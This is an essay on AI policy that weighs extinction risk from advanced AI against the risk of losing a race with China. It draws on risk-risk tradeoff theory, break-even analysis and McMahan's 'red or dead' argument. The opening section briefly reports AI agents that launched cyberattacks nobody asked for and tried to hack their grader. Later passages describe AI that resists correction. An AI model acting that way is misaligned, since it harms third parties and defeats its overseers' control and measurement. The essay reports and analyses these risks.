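# Weighing AI Extinction Risk Against Geopolitical Competition Risk in Policy Choice

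## What is the choice, and what is a risk-risk tradeoff?

Governments that regulate advanced artificial intelligence face two dangers that call for opposite policies. AI systems might escape human control and kill most or all people, which is a reason to develop them slowly. A rival state might build the most capable systems first and use them to dominate others, which is a reason to develop them fast. Reducing either danger can increase the other, a situation that researchers who study regulation call a risk-risk tradeoff. Since the 1980s, they have developed ways to compare such risks, mostly for medicines, pollution and road safety.

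### The dispute of September 2026

In September 2026, Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called on AI companies, including his own company Anthropic, to slow the rate at which they improve their models. His first reason was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and he feared this would outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. His second was an incident involving the developer OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents launched cyberattacks that nobody had asked for and tried to hack the program that graded them. The damage was small, but he wrote that a more capable swarm that was just as misaligned might be able to take over the entire internet within 6–12 months.

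Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on limits to their pace, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He did not ask anyone to stop training models. He argued that even one or two extra years before AI reached critical levels of capability would let researchers greatly reduce the risk. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly agreed with him. Many of their staff had acted earlier. *Trump calls the people asking to slow AI down a negative force* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in July 1,134 employees of AI laboratories signed a letter asking the US government to build the means to pace development.

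President Trump rejected the idea within two days. He told journalists at his golf resort in Ireland that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He said some guardrails were possible but named none, and he said that "negative forces" were raising "things that won't happen".

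Most of the people involved in this dispute fear both AI and China. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, told interviewers the same weekend that AI needed safety measures so that it "doesn't run away", and that losing the edge over China would be a national security threat. Anthropic has described how the Chinese Communist Party already uses AI to censor speech, repress dissidents, hack governments and strengthen its army. That November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

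Trump and Amodei disagree about the size of each danger. Trump treated catastrophe as something that will not happen and winning as all that matters. On those premises, any slowdown gives up ground for no benefit. Amodei takes catastrophe seriously and wrote, in a passage quoted in ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up "relatively little strategic advantage". Whether he is right depends on how large the American lead is and how quickly a slowdown would use it up.

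Others think Amodei asks for far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and advises stopping the car. He had first likened Amodei's proposal to slowing to 50 km/h. In November Anthropic said that for 14 days after training each new frontier model, it would not use that model for research on making future AI more capable. Häggström then revised his figure to 85 km/h.

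Comparing these positions requires terms with fixed meanings. *Extinction-level risk* is the chance that advanced AI kills all or nearly all people, or permanently removes humanity's control over its future. The main route to that outcome is *loss of control*, in which AI systems act against human intentions in ways people can no longer stop or correct. *Strategic loss* means that a rival state gains a lasting military, economic or political advantage through AI, without an extinction-level catastrophe. If a rival wins the race and its systems then kill everyone, that counts as extinction, not strategic loss. A *slowdown* is any policy that keeps development of the most advanced models below its maximum speed, and a *pause* is a slowdown that temporarily stops that development. Amodei wants a slowdown without a pause, while Häggström wants at least a pause.

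### Target risks and countervailing risks

The standard terms for such choices come from *Risk vs. Risk* (Graham and Wiener, 1995), a collection of case studies on health and the environment. The *target risk* is the risk that a policy aims to reduce. A *countervailing risk* is one that the policy creates or increases. When someone takes aspirin for a headache, the headache is the target risk and a possible upset stomach is the countervailing risk.

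When a government restricts AI to reduce extinction-level risk, that is the target risk, and strategic loss is the chief countervailing risk. These labels depend on what the policy is meant to prevent, not on which danger matters more. If the same government launched a crash programme to outpace China, strategic loss would become the target risk and extinction the countervailing risk.

A countervailing risk also differs from an ordinary cost. Wiener (1998), in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, explains the difference with a hospital. Treating one patient leaves doctors with less time and medicine for the next, which is a cost. But drugs would have side effects even if medicine were free and unlimited. Wiener calls harm from the treatment itself "iatrogenic" and regards countervailing risks as the iatrogenic injuries of government. In an AI slowdown, the revenue that AI companies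 lose is a cost, while a rival's gain in power is a side effect.

Graham and Wiener sort countervailing risks by whether the new risk is of the same kind as the old one and whether it falls on the same people. Rascoff and Revesz reproduce the four resulting types as a two-by-two grid in *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis*. The table adds examples that Rascoff and Revesz or Wiener discuss.

| Type | Kind of risk | People affected | Example |
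|---|---|---|---|
| Offset | Same | Same | A ban on cyclamate sweeteners, over a cancer risk, sent consumers to saccharin, which researchers then linked to cancer as well |
| Substitution | Different | Same | Aspirin eases a headache and upsets the stomach |
| Transfer | Same | Different | Early airbags saved adults in crashes and killed some children |
| Transformation | Different | Different | Cleaning up a toxic waste site protects neighbours from cancer and exposes the workers to accidents |

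### Where AI fits

Strategic loss is a substitution. The restricting government lowers its citizens' chance of dying in a catastrophe and raises their chance of living in a world that a rival dominates. The people are the same and the harm is of a different kind. (The fit is not perfect. Small neighbours of the rival might suffer most from its victory, and from the restricting government's side that part of the harm is a transformation.)

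A slowdown can also backfire if restrictions in one country move the most advanced work to a less careful rival. Lofstedt and Schlag (2016), in *Risk-risk tradeoffs*, describe this pattern in manufacturing, where strict rules in one nation export a hazard to nations with weaker rules and sometimes increase the total. Similarly, when the United States halted logging across large tracts of the Pacific Northwest to protect the spotted owl, buyers turned to cellulose from less sustainable sources, such as Siberia and Brazilian eucalyptus plantations. These are risk transfers, because the harm falls on other people. Displaced AI development is a risk offset, because if AI escaped control in the rival's laboratories and caused an extinction-level catastrophe, it would kill the same people the restriction was supposed to protect.

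The type of tradeoff determines what a government has to compare. In an offset, the restriction removes extinction-level risk at home but adds it abroad. On this count, the restriction is worthwhile if it removes more than it adds, and nobody has to decide how bad it would be to lose to China. In a substitution, the restriction lowers the chance of extinction but raises the chance of foreign dominance, so somebody has to judge how much worse extinction would be than foreign dominance.

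Trump's remarks in Ireland contained both arguments. "Whoever wins AI wins" is a substitution argument because it is about the value of winning. Superville and Tang report that he also said winning would help address the technology's risks. That is an offset argument, since it implies that American leadership makes the catastrophe less likely. Supporting the first argument requires evidence of what a state could do to others with a lasting advantage in AI. The second depends on whether the leader would be more careful than its rival and whether it would give up any of its lead to work on safety, which it could hardly do if it had to move at full speed to stay ahead.

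### Why doing nothing is also a policy

Wiener presents the doctor's problem as a choice between two gambles. An aggressive therapy may cure the patient or cause a severe side effect. With a milder therapy, or none at all, the patient may also improve or decline. Similarly, unrestricted AI development and a ban both carry risks, so neither is a neutral baseline that needs no justification.

No risk is therefore acceptable or unacceptable by itself. In a 1980 case about benzene, Justice Stevens of the US Supreme Court wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of death from a drink of chlorinated water was clearly insignificant, while a reasonable person might well act against a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from inhaling benzene. Wiener thinks this was a mistake. People may be right to live with the larger risk if every remedy is more dangerous, and right to remove the smaller one if removing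 it endangers nobody. The same objection applies to two common slogans about AI, "any chance of extinction is too high" and "we cannot afford to fall behind", because each mentions one danger and leaves out what it would take to avoid it.

Wiener notes that regulators, to be safe, often assume the worst about the risk they are targeting. If they make ordinary assumptions about the side effects, they will choose remedies that are too strong and can end up with more total risk. An AI policy has this flaw if it is based on the worst case for loss of control and the average case for Chinese dominance, or the reverse.

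His own standard is to maximise the difference between the target risk a policy removes and the countervailing risk it creates, while keeping down the cost of the analysis. With existing means, more protection against one risk usually leaves less against the other. Sometimes a new approach reduces both risks, as when engineers design an airbag that saves more adults and kills fewer children. Graham and Wiener call this a risk-superior move, and their method includes looking for one.

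Rascoff and Revesz argue that the method is biased against regulation because analysts who look for harmful side effects tend to overlook helpful ones. For example, stricter limits on carbon monoxide in car exhaust also cut deaths from accidental poisoning and suicide. Lofstedt and Schlag partly agree, but they add that the method's main proponents do say analysts should count side benefits. Overlooking these benefits could be a serious mistake in AI policy. Amodei expects a slowdown to give society time to deliberate about how it uses the technology, and slower progress might also give defenders time to prepare for AI-assisted cyberattacks. But a slowdown would delay the medical advances he hopes for.

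Other critics say that many supposed tradeoffs rest on weak evidence. Graham and Wiener have disputed this case by case, but Wiener concedes that people exaggerate some of them. It is easy to claim that a restriction would hand the future to China, but comparing the risks requires showing how much the restriction would raise the chance of that outcome, which is much harder.

### Why regulators see one risk at a time

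Governments often fail to weigh both sides, even though doing so is plainly sensible. Wiener (2020), in *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, gives several reasons. Agencies have their own missions and sometimes narrow legal powers, and responsibility is split among specialised bodies. Officials rely on mental shortcuts, as everyone does, and analysing side effects takes time and money. The people who would suffer the side effects often have no say in the decision. Esty, in *What's the Risk in Risk?*, puts much of the blame on the US Congress, which writes the laws piecemeal and does little to reward officials who look beyond their own field.

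Medicine offers some evidence that institutions matter more than careless individuals. A Harvard team examined over 30,000 hospital records from New York State and found that the care itself injured patients in 3.7% of hospitalisations, and that about one in seven of these injuries was fatal. By the figures Wiener cites, 72.3% of the injuries did not come from a physician's error. A common cause was that staff in one part of the hospital did not tell staff in another about, for instance, a patient's allergy.

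Haste makes the problem worse. After the scandal over mad cow disease, regulators in England feared that reusable instruments for tonsil operations might spread the human form of the disease. Nobody had proved that this was happening, but the regulators switched surgeons to single-use instruments. Lofstedt and Schlag report that several hundred patients bled excessively and one died before the regulators reversed the decision, less than a year later.

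AI policy is open to the same failures, which can lead policymakers to give too much weight to either risk. An agency responsible for AI accidents has little reason to consider how many months its rules might set the country back in a race with China, and a defence ministry has little reason to ask whether that race makes an accident more likely. Officials may overestimate the danger of an accident after a frightening incident, or the danger of falling behind after a rival releases an impressive model. People in countries that build no frontier AI would also die in an extinction, but they have almost no say in how Washington or Beijing weighs that risk.

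Wiener generally wants regulators to adjust their rules as they learn from experience. He makes an exception for existential risks, those that might end all life or civilisation, because nobody could learn from such an event afterwards. He argues that these risks present the strongest case for acting in advance, but that the precautions can carry grave risks of their own, so governments face what he calls "catastrophe–catastrophe trade-offs". These are harder to judge than the trade-off posed by passenger-side airbags, which had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children by 1997, according to American regulators. No government has such a count for AI extinction or for a lost AI race, so governments have to choose under *deep uncertainty*, where experts cannot agree on the probabilities, on the model that produces them, or on how to value the outcomes.

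## How much added strategic risk is a cut in extinction risk worth?

Even without a reliable estimate of how bad extinction would be, a government can calculate how bad it would have to be to justify a restriction on AI. Economists call this break-even or threshold analysis. If the threshold is, for example, six times as bad as losing to a rival, officials only have to judge whether extinction is worse than that, which is easier than putting a value on humanity's future.

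### The break-even test

Suppose the race to build advanced AI can end in one of three ways: one's own side leads safely, a rival wins without a catastrophe (a strategic loss), or an extinction-level catastrophe happens. If a safe lead has a harm of 0 and a strategic loss has a harm of 1, the harm of a catastrophe is the *severity ratio*, *R*. This ratio is how many times worse a catastrophe is than a strategic loss, when both are compared with a safe lead. For someone who thinks extinction would be fifty times as bad as Chinese dominance, *R* is 50.

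A policy's expected harm is the sum of each harm multiplied by its probability:

Expected harm = *R* × (chance of catastrophe) + 1 × (chance of strategic loss)

Now suppose a restriction lowers the chance of catastrophe by *a* and raises the chance of strategic loss by *b*. It removes *R* × *a* of expected harm and adds *b*. It is worthwhile if it removes more than it adds, which means that

*R* > *b* / *a*

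The fraction *b*/*a* is the *break-even ratio*. If a restriction lowers the chance of extinction by 1 percentage point and raises the chance of strategic loss by 5 points, the ratio is 5, and someone should support the restriction only if they think extinction is more than five times as bad as strategic loss. Wiener likewise compares linked risks by the rate at which a policy exchanges one for another.

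Both *a* and *b* are in percentage points. A rule that cuts the chance of catastrophe from 2% to 1% halves it, but *a* is 1 point, the same as for a rule that cuts it from 20% to 19%.

In some cases the severity ratio *R* makes no difference. A restriction that lowers the chance of catastrophe without raising the chance of strategic loss is a risk-superior move and passes the test at any *R*. No *R* can justify a restriction that raises the chance of strategic loss without lowering the chance of catastrophe, so even someone who regards extinction as infinitely bad has to show that the restriction would make it less likely.

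Restrictions have other costs too, chiefly the benefits of AI that arrive late. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, argues that governments need not wait for exact figures before they act on AI's dangers. But he accepts that a regulation might be unjustified if the innovation it holds back is worth more than the harm it prevents. To include such costs, express them in the same unit as everything else, as a fraction of a strategic loss, and call the total *c*. The test becomes

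*R* > (*b* + *c*) / *a*

In the example above, if the delay is 1% as bad as a strategic loss, the break-even ratio rises from 5 to 6. Side benefits, such as extra time to strengthen defences against cyberattacks, reduce *c* and can make it negative. The conversion is hard because someone has to decide how many years of delayed medical progress are as bad as living under a rival's dominance.

### How a restriction can move the danger abroad

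It is tempting to read *a* straight off the improvement in safety at home. That would be a mistake, because a rival that wins the race might also lose control of its systems. The total risk combines the two possibilities:

Total catastrophe risk = P(we lead) × our risk + P(rival leads) × rival's risk

Here, "we lead" means that our side is the first to build AI powerful enough to cause extinction. "Our risk" is the chance that this AI then causes extinction, and "rival's risk" is the same chance if the rival builds such AI first. The chance of strategic loss is P(rival leads) × (1 − rival's risk), because a rival's victory that ends in extinction counts as extinction, not as strategic loss.

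A restriction on AI lowers extinction risk, but it may also lower our chance of leading. Counterterrorism has a similar problem. In *Comment on Cost-Benefit Analysis of Homeland Security Regulation*, Lakdawalla urged the US government to prefer protective measures that reduce the risk to society as a whole over those that only shift it from one set of targets to another.

Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that we have an 85% chance of leading before any restriction. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if we lead and 20% if the rival, which is less careful, leads. The total catastrophe risk is then 0.85 × 10% + 0.15 × 20% = 11.5%. The chance of strategic loss, in which the rival leads and no catastrophe occurs, is 0.15 × 80% = 12%. That leaves a 76.5% chance that we lead safely.

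A restriction then halves our risk to 5%. The table shows how the result depends on the restriction's effect on our chance of leading.

| Our chance of leading | Total catastrophe risk | Strategic loss | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85%, no restriction | 11.5% | 12% | – |
| 85%, restricted | 7.25% | 12% | 0 |
| 80%, restricted | 8% | 16% | 1.1 |
| 70%, restricted | 9.5% | 24% | 6 |
| 60%, restricted | 11% | 32% | 40 |
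| 50%, restricted | 12.5% | 40% | None: extinction risk rises |

If our chance of leading falls to 70%, the restriction removes 2 points of catastrophe risk and adds 12 points of strategic loss. It halves our own risk, but total catastrophe risk falls by only about a sixth, and the chance of leading safely drops by 10 points, to 66.5%. The break-even ratio is 6, so someone would accept the restriction only if they thought a catastrophe was more than six times as bad as a strategic loss.

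If our chance of leading falls to 60%, the ratio is 40. It rises this steeply because each point of probability that passes to the rival both increases the strategic loss and shrinks the reduction in catastrophe risk. If our chance of leading stayed at 85%, the restriction would remove 85% × 5 = 4.25 points of catastrophe risk. Each point that passes to the rival replaces a 5% risk with a 20% risk, which adds back 0.15 points. The gain is gone after about 28 points, when our chance of leading is about 57%. Below that level, the restriction makes extinction more likely.

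The rival's carelessness matters about as much. Suppose again that the restriction lowers our chance of leading to 70%. If the rival is as careful as we were before the restriction, with a risk of 10%, the break-even ratio falls from 6 to 3.9. If the rival's risk is 30%, the ratio rises to 21, and if it is more than a third, the restriction increases the total risk of extinction. If the rival were more careful than we would be even under the restriction, losing the lead would reduce the total risk.

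So people who agree about how bad extinction would be can still disagree about a slowdown. Amodei believes a modest slowdown would give up little strategic advantage, which puts him near the top of the table, where almost anyone would accept the trade. A critic who expects the same slowdown to give China an even chance of winning is at the bottom, and should oppose it even if she cares only about extinction.

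The formula treats the race as having a single winner and holds the rival's conduct fixed. A real rival might respond by slowing down or speeding up, and game theorists have modelled both responses. Jackson (2007), in *Assessing the Benefits of Homeland Security Efforts*, similarly warns that analysts have to treat terrorism as a dynamic threat because attackers respond to defences.

### How regulators already use break-even analysis

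American regulators have long used the simpler version of this test. Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits* (2022) illustrates it with a project that would bring $60 million in benefits, cost $55 million and kill a thousand sea otters. Nobody knows what a sea otter is worth in dollars. But the project's other benefits exceed its costs by $5 million, so the loss of the otters would outweigh that gain only if each were worth more than $5,000. Officials can debate whether an otter is worth that much without agreeing on an exact price.

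The main guidance on such calculations is Circular A-4, which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) first issued in 2003. OMB reviews the analyses that federal agencies must do for major regulations. In the 2003 text, OMB advised agencies to consider a threshold analysis when they could not quantify an important effect. It also told them to count "ancillary impacts", which include countervailing risks.

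The November 2023 revision of OMB's *Circular A-4* went further by defining the method and applying it to catastrophes. It defined the method as finding how small a regulation's unpriced benefits, or how large its unpriced costs, could be before its net benefit fell to zero. For a catastrophe, an agency might know roughly how much damage the disaster would do but not how much a rule would lower its probability. The agency could then calculate the reduction needed to justify the rule's cost. OMB warned agencies not to imply that they knew the answer for certain.

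The revised Circular A-4 was to apply to proposed rules from March 2024 and to all remaining final rules from January 2025, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2023). On 12 February 2025 the Trump administration's OMB rescinded it and reinstated the 2003 version. OMB's list of memoranda up to late June 2026 contains no further change, so the 2003 version is in force. Both versions provide for break-even analysis.

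Many agencies do not follow the guidance closely. Robinson (2025), in *Guidance Is Not Enough*, notes that analyses of many major regulations lack reasonably complete estimates of benefits and costs, and that some do not quantify benefits at all. She attributes this partly to a shortage of training, data and money, and doubts that better wording in the circular would fix it.

Counterterrorism is the closest precedent for AI because its officials also face rare disasters, unknown probabilities and an adversary who adapts. Farrow and Shapiro (2009), in *The Benefit-Cost Analysis of Security Focused Regulations*, found that security rules had mostly not undergone the benefit-cost analysis that is routine for transport or environmental rules. One reason people gave was that the probabilities and consequences of attacks were too complex or too poorly understood. The Department of Homeland Security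 used break-even analysis instead.

The department's glossary, which the IADC Lexicon reproduces, explains the procedure. Analysts calculate the lowest probability of attack at which a security measure would be worth its cost. If decision makers believe the actual probability is higher, they can expect the benefits to exceed the cost. In the glossary's sample case, a policy would have been worth its cost only if it made an attack a hundred times less likely. Officials thought such a large reduction improbable and rejected the policy.

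The research organisation RAND applied the approach to a rule on travellers who enter the United States by land from elsewhere in the Western Hemisphere. Its analysts judged that the available data and methods could not support an ordinary estimate of the rule's security benefits, so they combined a model of terrorism risk with a break-even calculation. Writers in Slate used the same method to calculate how many attacks would have had to take place to justify the whole increase in domestic security spending.

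These calculations still depend on a guess about the size of the threat. Suppose a new counterterrorism agency would cost $500 million a year. If attacks would otherwise cost the country an average of $1 billion a year, the agency has to prevent half of that damage to break even. If they would cost $10 billion, it has to prevent only a twentieth.

In the sea otter project, only the value of an otter is unknown, since the $5,000 threshold follows from figures that everyone accepts. For an AI restriction, both the severity ratio and the break-even ratio that officials have to compare it with are uncertain. The break-even ratio depends on five disputed numbers: our chance of leading before and after the restriction, our risk before and after it, and the rival's risk.

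OMB suggested a way to present cases with more than one unknown. Its example is a pollution rule that costs $200 million a year and saves lives worth $190 million. The pollution also makes 100,000 people miss an average of two days of work or school each year, but nobody knows how many of those missed days the rule would prevent or what each is worth. The rule breaks even if it prevents all of them and a day is worth $50, or half of them at $100, or a tenth of them at $500. These combinations form a curve that separates the cases where the rule is worthwhile from those where it is not.

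We can do the same for AI with the illustrative numbers above. The curve passes through a severity ratio of 1.1 when our chance of leading falls to 80%, 6 when it falls to 70%, and 40 when it falls to 60%. An official unsure of both quantities can check whether all the combinations she finds plausible lie on the same side of the curve. If they do, she doesn't need an exact value for either.

### Does the method hide guesses or expose them?

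The method's best-known defender is Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who ran the OMB office that reviews regulations. In *The Limits of Quantification*, Sunstein (2014) recommends break-even analysis when agencies cannot quantify a rule's benefits or costs. He thinks it works best when an agency can at least set an upper or lower bound on the missing quantity. For example, the decision is easy if even the lowest plausible benefit exceeds the cost.

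In *Breaking Bad*, Farber (2014) doubts that officials can set such bounds reliably. Agencies turn to break-even analysis because they know too little to make a single good estimate, and he sees little reason to trust their highest and lowest estimates more. Agencies have often failed to imagine disasters that later happened, such as terrorists using passenger jets as weapons or a tsunami causing a nuclear meltdown. Groups of like-minded officials tend to dismiss contrary evidence, and after years without an accident they can come to believe that the danger is negligible. Farber fears that a tidy threshold will make officials too confident in what may be a highly subjective judgement.

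He worries most about unlikely but extreme outcomes. He argues that it is a mistake to decide only on whether the harm will probably exceed the break-even point, because a small chance of a much larger harm can justify action. For AI, this means the formula should use the average estimate of risk rather than the most likely one. If an official thinks her country's risk is most likely 1%, but sees a one-in-ten chance that it is 50%, the average is 5.9%, almost six times her best guess.

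Farber also objects to how people judge whether a threshold is reasonable. Sunstein suggests that a sea otter should not count for more than a human life, which regulators then valued at about $9 million. But that figure comes from the extra pay workers demand for slightly riskier jobs, while an otter's value comes from tourism, ecology and people's concern for animals. Farber likens this to comparing the weight of an apple with the colour of an orange. It is easy to make the same mistake with a severity ratio, since extinction and foreign dominance are bad in very different ways, and a ratio such as 6 or 40 can seem high or low depending on how the two outcomes are described.

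Farber's last objection is that break-even analysis encourages officials to treat a decision as all or nothing. A rule that passes the test is better than no rule, but a stricter or milder version might be better still. The US Justice Department's standards to prevent rape in prisons passed the test so easily that several commentators asked for stricter ones. The department declined, for reasons Farber considers dubious.

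The worked example shows how serious this error could be. The restriction in that example halves our risk to 5% but reduces our chance of leading the race to 70%, which gives a break-even ratio of 6. A milder option might lower our risk only to 7% but keep our chance of leading at 80%. Total catastrophe risk would then be 9.6%, compared with 9.5% under the strict restriction, and the chance of strategic loss would be 16% instead of 24%. Moving from the milder option to the strict one removes 0.1 percentage points of catastrophe risk and adds 8 points of strategic loss, a break-even ratio of 80. Someone with a severity ratio of 10 would approve the strict restriction if it were the only proposal, but should prefer the milder one. Governments therefore need to apply the test to each step up in strictness, not just to the whole package.

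In an essay on financial regulation, Sunstein concedes that the method falls short of a full cost-benefit analysis, since people use it when important variables are missing, but he maintains that it still tests whether a measure would make society better off. He argues more broadly that working with numbers directs officials' attention to a policy's likely consequences, when they might otherwise rely on anecdote, intuition or the wishes of powerful interest groups.

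This defence is persuasive if officials publish the inputs along with the ratio. A government that decides by intuition also makes assumptions about the lead, how careful the rival is and how bad extinction would be, but nobody else can see or dispute them. Amodei's "relatively little strategic advantage" might mean that the chance of leading falls by 2 percentage points or by 15. With the other numbers in the worked example, the break-even ratio would be 0.4 in the first case and 6 in the second.

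## How much worse is extinction than losing to a rival?

During the Cold War, people asked whether it was better to be "red or dead", that is, to live under Soviet domination or die in a nuclear war. Western governments faced a tradeoff much like the one over AI. Nuclear weapons made Soviet domination less likely, but keeping them risked a war that might end humanity. In *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations* (1986), the philosopher Jefferson McMahan turned the slogan into an argument that accounts for how likely each outcome is.

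### McMahan's argument

The argument runs as follows:

1. Nuclear war would be worse than Soviet domination (a) for future generations, (b) for people in the United States and its allies, and (c) for everyone else, including the Soviets.
2. It is therefore considerably more important to prevent nuclear war than to prevent Soviet domination.
3. Nuclear deterrence will probably prevent Soviet domination, but it carries a significant chance of nuclear war, even within about 30 years.
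4. If the United States gave up its nuclear weapons and relied on conventional defence, nuclear war would become less likely. Soviet domination would become more likely, but not by significantly more.
5. The other bad effects of the change would not outweigh this benefit.
6. One policy is better than another if it lowers the chance of a very bad outcome, even if it raises the chance of a significantly less bad one. This holds as long as the increase is not significantly greater than the decrease and other harms do not tip the balance.
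7. Unilateral nuclear disarmament would therefore be better than deterrence as the United States then practised it.

McMahan thought a small arsenal, just large enough to deter a nuclear attack, might be better than either disarmament or a larger arsenal.

In support of 1b, McMahan pointed out that most people who already lived under Soviet domination found their lives worth living, while a nuclear war would probably kill most Americans. Some people said they would rather die than live under the Soviets. He replied that Soviet rule would leave them free to choose death, but a war would also kill neighbours who wanted to live. He also expected any government that emerged after the war to be authoritarian, so the survivors would lose their freedom anyway.

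Premises 3 and 4 are empirical claims, and McMahan saw that the argument depends heavily on them. If nuclear war were very unlikely under deterrence, disarmament could hardly make it less likely, but it could still greatly raise the chance of Soviet domination. Similarly, an AI restriction cannot remove 5 percentage points of extinction-level risk if the risk is only 1% without it.

Premise 6 is a cautious version of the break-even test. It covers policies that raise the chance of the lesser harm by about as much as they lower the chance of the greater one, so that the break-even ratio is near 1 or below it. Such a policy passes if the severity ratio is comfortably above 1, even if we don't know the exact figure. In the worked example, premise 6 supports the restriction that cuts our chance of leading to 80%, where the break-even ratio is 1.1. It does not settle the case where our chance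 falls to 70% and the break-even ratio is 6, because that depends on how much worse extinction is. McMahan accepted this, writing that the more important it is to prevent nuclear war, the greater the added chance of Soviet domination we should accept.

He allowed one exception to premise 6. If disarmament made Soviet domination nearly certain, it might be rational to keep the weapons, even if disarmament lowered the chance of war by about as much as it raised the chance of domination. But expected harm gives little support to this exception. Suppose deterrence carries a 60% chance of war and a 30% chance of domination, and disarmament changes these to 2% and 95%. If domination counts as 1 unit of harm and war as 2, the expected harm is 1.5 under deterrence and 0.99 under disarmament. Disarmament cuts the chance of avoiding both disasters from 10% to 3%, but the expected harm already includes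 that loss. Someone who still prefers deterrence attaches extra value to the chance of avoiding both, as the philosopher Gregory Kavka did in a rule that competes with premise 6.

### Why future generations carry most of the weight

McMahan regarded premise 1a, about future generations, as the distinctive part of his argument. We can see why it matters by first counting only people alive today. If a rival's dominance would take away, on average, a tenth of the value of their remaining lives, the severity ratio is 10, because extinction would take away all of it. If dominance would take away half, the ratio is 2.

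The average loss has to cover everyone, including the rival's own citizens. McMahan thought that for many of the world's people, life in a Soviet-dominated world might be no worse than it already was. He asked whether one would rather have been a dissident in Poland in the 1980s or in Iran under the Shah, an American ally. If a rival's victory hurts some countries badly and leaves most others about as well off as before, the average loss is small and the ratio is high.

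Counting future people can raise the ratio much further. Suppose that humanity would last another hundred generations if it avoided extinction, each the size of the present one, and that the rival's rule would end within a lifetime and halve the value of life until then. Extinction would then destroy the value of 101 generations, while strategic loss would destroy half the value of one, so the ratio would rise from 2 to 202.

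Many people reject this step because someone who never exists cannot miss being alive. They think concern for our descendants gives us a reason to spare them from tyranny if they exist, but no reason to make sure that they exist. McMahan answered with a point from the philosopher Derek Parfit. If the Soviets took over the world, different couples would meet and children would be conceived at different times, so before long everyone alive would be someone who would not otherwise have been born. If their lives were worth living, they could not complain that Soviet rule had made them worse off. Any reason to spare future people from tyranny must therefore be impersonal, meaning that it does not depend on harm to particular individuals. McMahan thought that from an impersonal point of view, it matters more that future people exist than that they live in freedom.

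His other main argument starts from a case that few people dispute. It is wrong to create someone whose life would be worse than no life at all, and the natural explanation is that this harms the person. If so, creating someone with a good life benefits that person. So if we have some reason to benefit people, we have some reason to create happy people.

This argument seems to imply that failing to settle a second planet would be as bad as letting humanity die out, if each deprived the same number of people of life. McMahan replied that extinction is worse because it also ends the development of human culture and robs living people's projects of much of their meaning. The argument may also imply that an enormous population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller, flourishing one. To avoid this, he gave quality of life priority over the number of lives and held that below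 a certain quality, no increase in numbers could make up for a further decline. These limits make it hard to defend a ratio of 202 by counting people alone. But future generations dominate the comparison even if they are given only modest weight. If the hundred later generations together count for as much as ten present ones, the ratio is still 22.

### What economists think survival is worth

Economists have asked a slightly different question, which is how much extinction risk people should accept in return for the wealth that advanced AI might bring. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, starts from the values that American regulators put on a life. A year of life is worth about $250,000 to the average American, or roughly six times what that person consumes in a year. He then supposes that AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year and carries a 1% chance of human extinction each year. (He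 says he made up the risk figures to illustrate the tradeoff.)

In this model, people should keep using the AI until a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption. Ten is the growth rate (10%) divided by the yearly extinction risk (1%). How long that takes depends on relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. When it is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, without limit, and people should run the AI for 40 years. That makes them 55 times richer and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. When it is 2, well-being has a ceiling, and they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. If the yearly risk is 2%, the threshold falls to five, and they should stop immediately because a year of life is already worth more than five times annual consumption.

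This simple model leaves out growth that would happen without AI. An extension of *The AI Dilemma* written for the effective altruism community includes that growth and finds a weaker case for accepting high risks.

Jones's second model does include such growth, and it replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble. Either the AI kills everyone at once or it works safely from then on. The largest risk worth taking is

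Tolerable risk = 1 − (welfare without AI ÷ welfare with safe AI)

Extinction has a welfare of zero, so compared with safe AI, extinction is 1 divided by the tolerable risk times as bad as going without advanced AI. If the tolerable risk is 5%, for example, extinction is 20 times as bad. This is a severity ratio with "no advanced AI" in place of "a rival wins".

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, make the same comparison within a larger model. In theirs, extinction requires AI that can do all economically valuable work (with probability *p*₁) and that takes over society's key decisions (*p*₂). Its goals then either conflict with human flourishing from the start (*p*₃), or fit at first but resist correction when circumstances change (*p*₄). The total risk is

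P(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄

If each probability is one half, the total is about 19%. Growiec and Prettner ask how much risk a benevolent planner would tolerate if AI raised growth from 1.75% to 30% a year and the planner discounted future well-being at 3% a year. They do not estimate the true risk. The table gives their results for an immediate, one-off risk and the ratios that follow from them.

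| Model | Relative risk aversion | Tolerable extinction risk | Implied ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, 10% growth | 1.01 | 35% | 3 |
| Jones, 10% growth | 2 | 4.9% | 20 |
| Jones, 10% growth | 3 | 1.9% | 53 |
| Jones, 10% growth and lifespans double | 2 | 29% | 3.4 |
| Growiec and Prettner | 1 | 45% | 2.2 |
| Growiec and Prettner, baseline | 1.5 | 0.28% | 360 |
| Growiec and Prettner | 2 | 0.001% | 87,000 |

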